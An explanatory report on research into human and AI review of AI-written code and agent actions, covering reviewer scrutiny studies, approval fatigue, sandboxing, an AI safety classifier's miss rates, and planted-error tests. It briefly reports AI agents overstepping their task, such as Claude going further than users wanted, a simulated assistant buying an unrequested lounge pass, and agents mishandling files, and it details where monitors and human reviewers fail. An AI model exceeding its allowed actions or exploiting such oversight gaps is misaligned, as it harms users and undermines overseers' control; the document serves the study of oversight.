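Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61% said they required more evidence to approve AI-written changes than human-written ones.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at a passage when it carried the label. But their eyes moved across it in steps of about the same length with or without the label, and the researchers take this to mean that they read labelled passages no more thoroughly.

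Butler and colleagues had each engineer review four short pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. Telling reviewers that the author had used AI did not detectably change their ratings. Presenting the author as a senior engineer instead of a beginner raised their ratings of the same code. Senior reviewers were no less prone to this than junior ones. Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the experiment the researchers required at least one comment.

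Neither team measured what share of the planted bugs reviewers found. Khojah and colleagues told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and Butler and colleagues recorded ratings and the number of comments. The best guide to error rates is still the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which programmers approved between 30% and 48% of wrong programs.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 385 participants had to accept or reject a proposed revision. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect. Reviewers with little time may also make more mistakes on large changes, but the evidence on size comes mainly from the records of real projects, not experiments. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* reports that projects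 accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of human ones, and lists size among the reasons for rejection.

Seniority doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will find a bug. In coding sessions for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a developer with about a year and a half of professional experience caught a critical authorisation flaw that more senior participants missed. This is only one case, but it suggests that security knowledge may matter more than years in the job.

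Reviewers also have more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its pull requests with AI. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The rates at which developers later reversed or fixed changes stayed flat. The code may have needed few comments, or the automated reviewers, which soon covered more pull requests than people did, may have caught the errors. But developers don't reverse or fix flaws that nobody has noticed, so the flat rates don't rule out worse reviewing.

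### Fewer requests, sorted by risk

The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. OpenAI runs Codex in a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can act without asking permission. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. An AI reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of the refused cases, so only three requests reached a person.

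*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and concludes that asking for approval every time can be less safe than asking less often. This result comes from a model, and real reviewers may tire more slowly or quickly than it assumes.

In one experiment, people did not block more unrequested actions when they had fewer actions to approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. When an AI handled eight routine actions and left ten for the user, people blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and blocked only about 40%, mainly because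 they set most rules to "ask" and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up.

Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so Yan's result is weak evidence about developers who face hundreds. Yan's participants who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, and at that pace OpenAI's 720 requests would take more than an hour and a half. They also did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because more than a third of their requests went beyond the task, while each tester had only one dangerous command to find.

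Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on several plans in August 2026, lets Claude read and search files and make edits inside the project, where developers can review the changes later. It sends riskier actions to the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. At the measured rates, the classifier would block about eight of the ten harmful requests in the example above and about four of the harmless ones, approving 98.8% of all requests. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

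Asking developers less often also won't help if they can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative approval requests to 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

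### An AI reviewer before the human one

In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs to people reviewing code written by ChatGPT. An AI reviewer now checks every pull request at OpenAI.

AI reviewers detect some bugs more reliably than others. In small tests for *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught five textbook errors, including a mistake in the leap-year rule, on every run. For bugs that required specialist knowledge to recognise, AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

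A human reviewer is most useful when they catch what the AI misses, which Anthropic's testers rarely did. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands, and the testers caught only six of those (5%), though they caught 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught. Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve each command would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%. In practice, a person who knows that an AI has already approved a change might look even less closely, as fact-checkers did when they over-relied on an AI's verdict.

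### Planted errors and practice

Developers who rarely see permission requests may get worse at recognising dangerous ones. But answering hundreds of requests probably doesn't train them well either, because nearly all are harmless, and a developer who approves a harmful one may not find out for weeks. In the Czech experiment on AI-written text, practice helped only the people who got feedback.

Planted errors could provide that feedback. An employer could occasionally show a developer a dangerous command that won't run, then immediately tell them whether they caught it. Like golden questions in labelling work, these tests would also measure attention, which approval rates can't measure. Anthropic planted only one command per person, so its experiment doesn't show whether regular tests would keep developers alert.

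Identifying a careless developer would take fewer planted commands than identifying a careless annotator would take golden questions, because an annotator who guesses between two answers passes half the checks, while a developer who approves by reflex fails nearly all of them. Suppose a careful developer catches 90% of planted commands and an inattentive one catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. If developers had to catch at least two of three planted commands to pass, about 3% of careful developers would fail and about 5% of inattentive ones would pass.

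The planted commands would have to resemble mistakes that agents really make, since obviously dangerous ones would test only whether developers notice obvious danger. Planting bugs in pull requests takes more staff time, because reviewers may spend half an hour on a bug that their employer planted, and someone has to remove every bug they miss before the code goes live.
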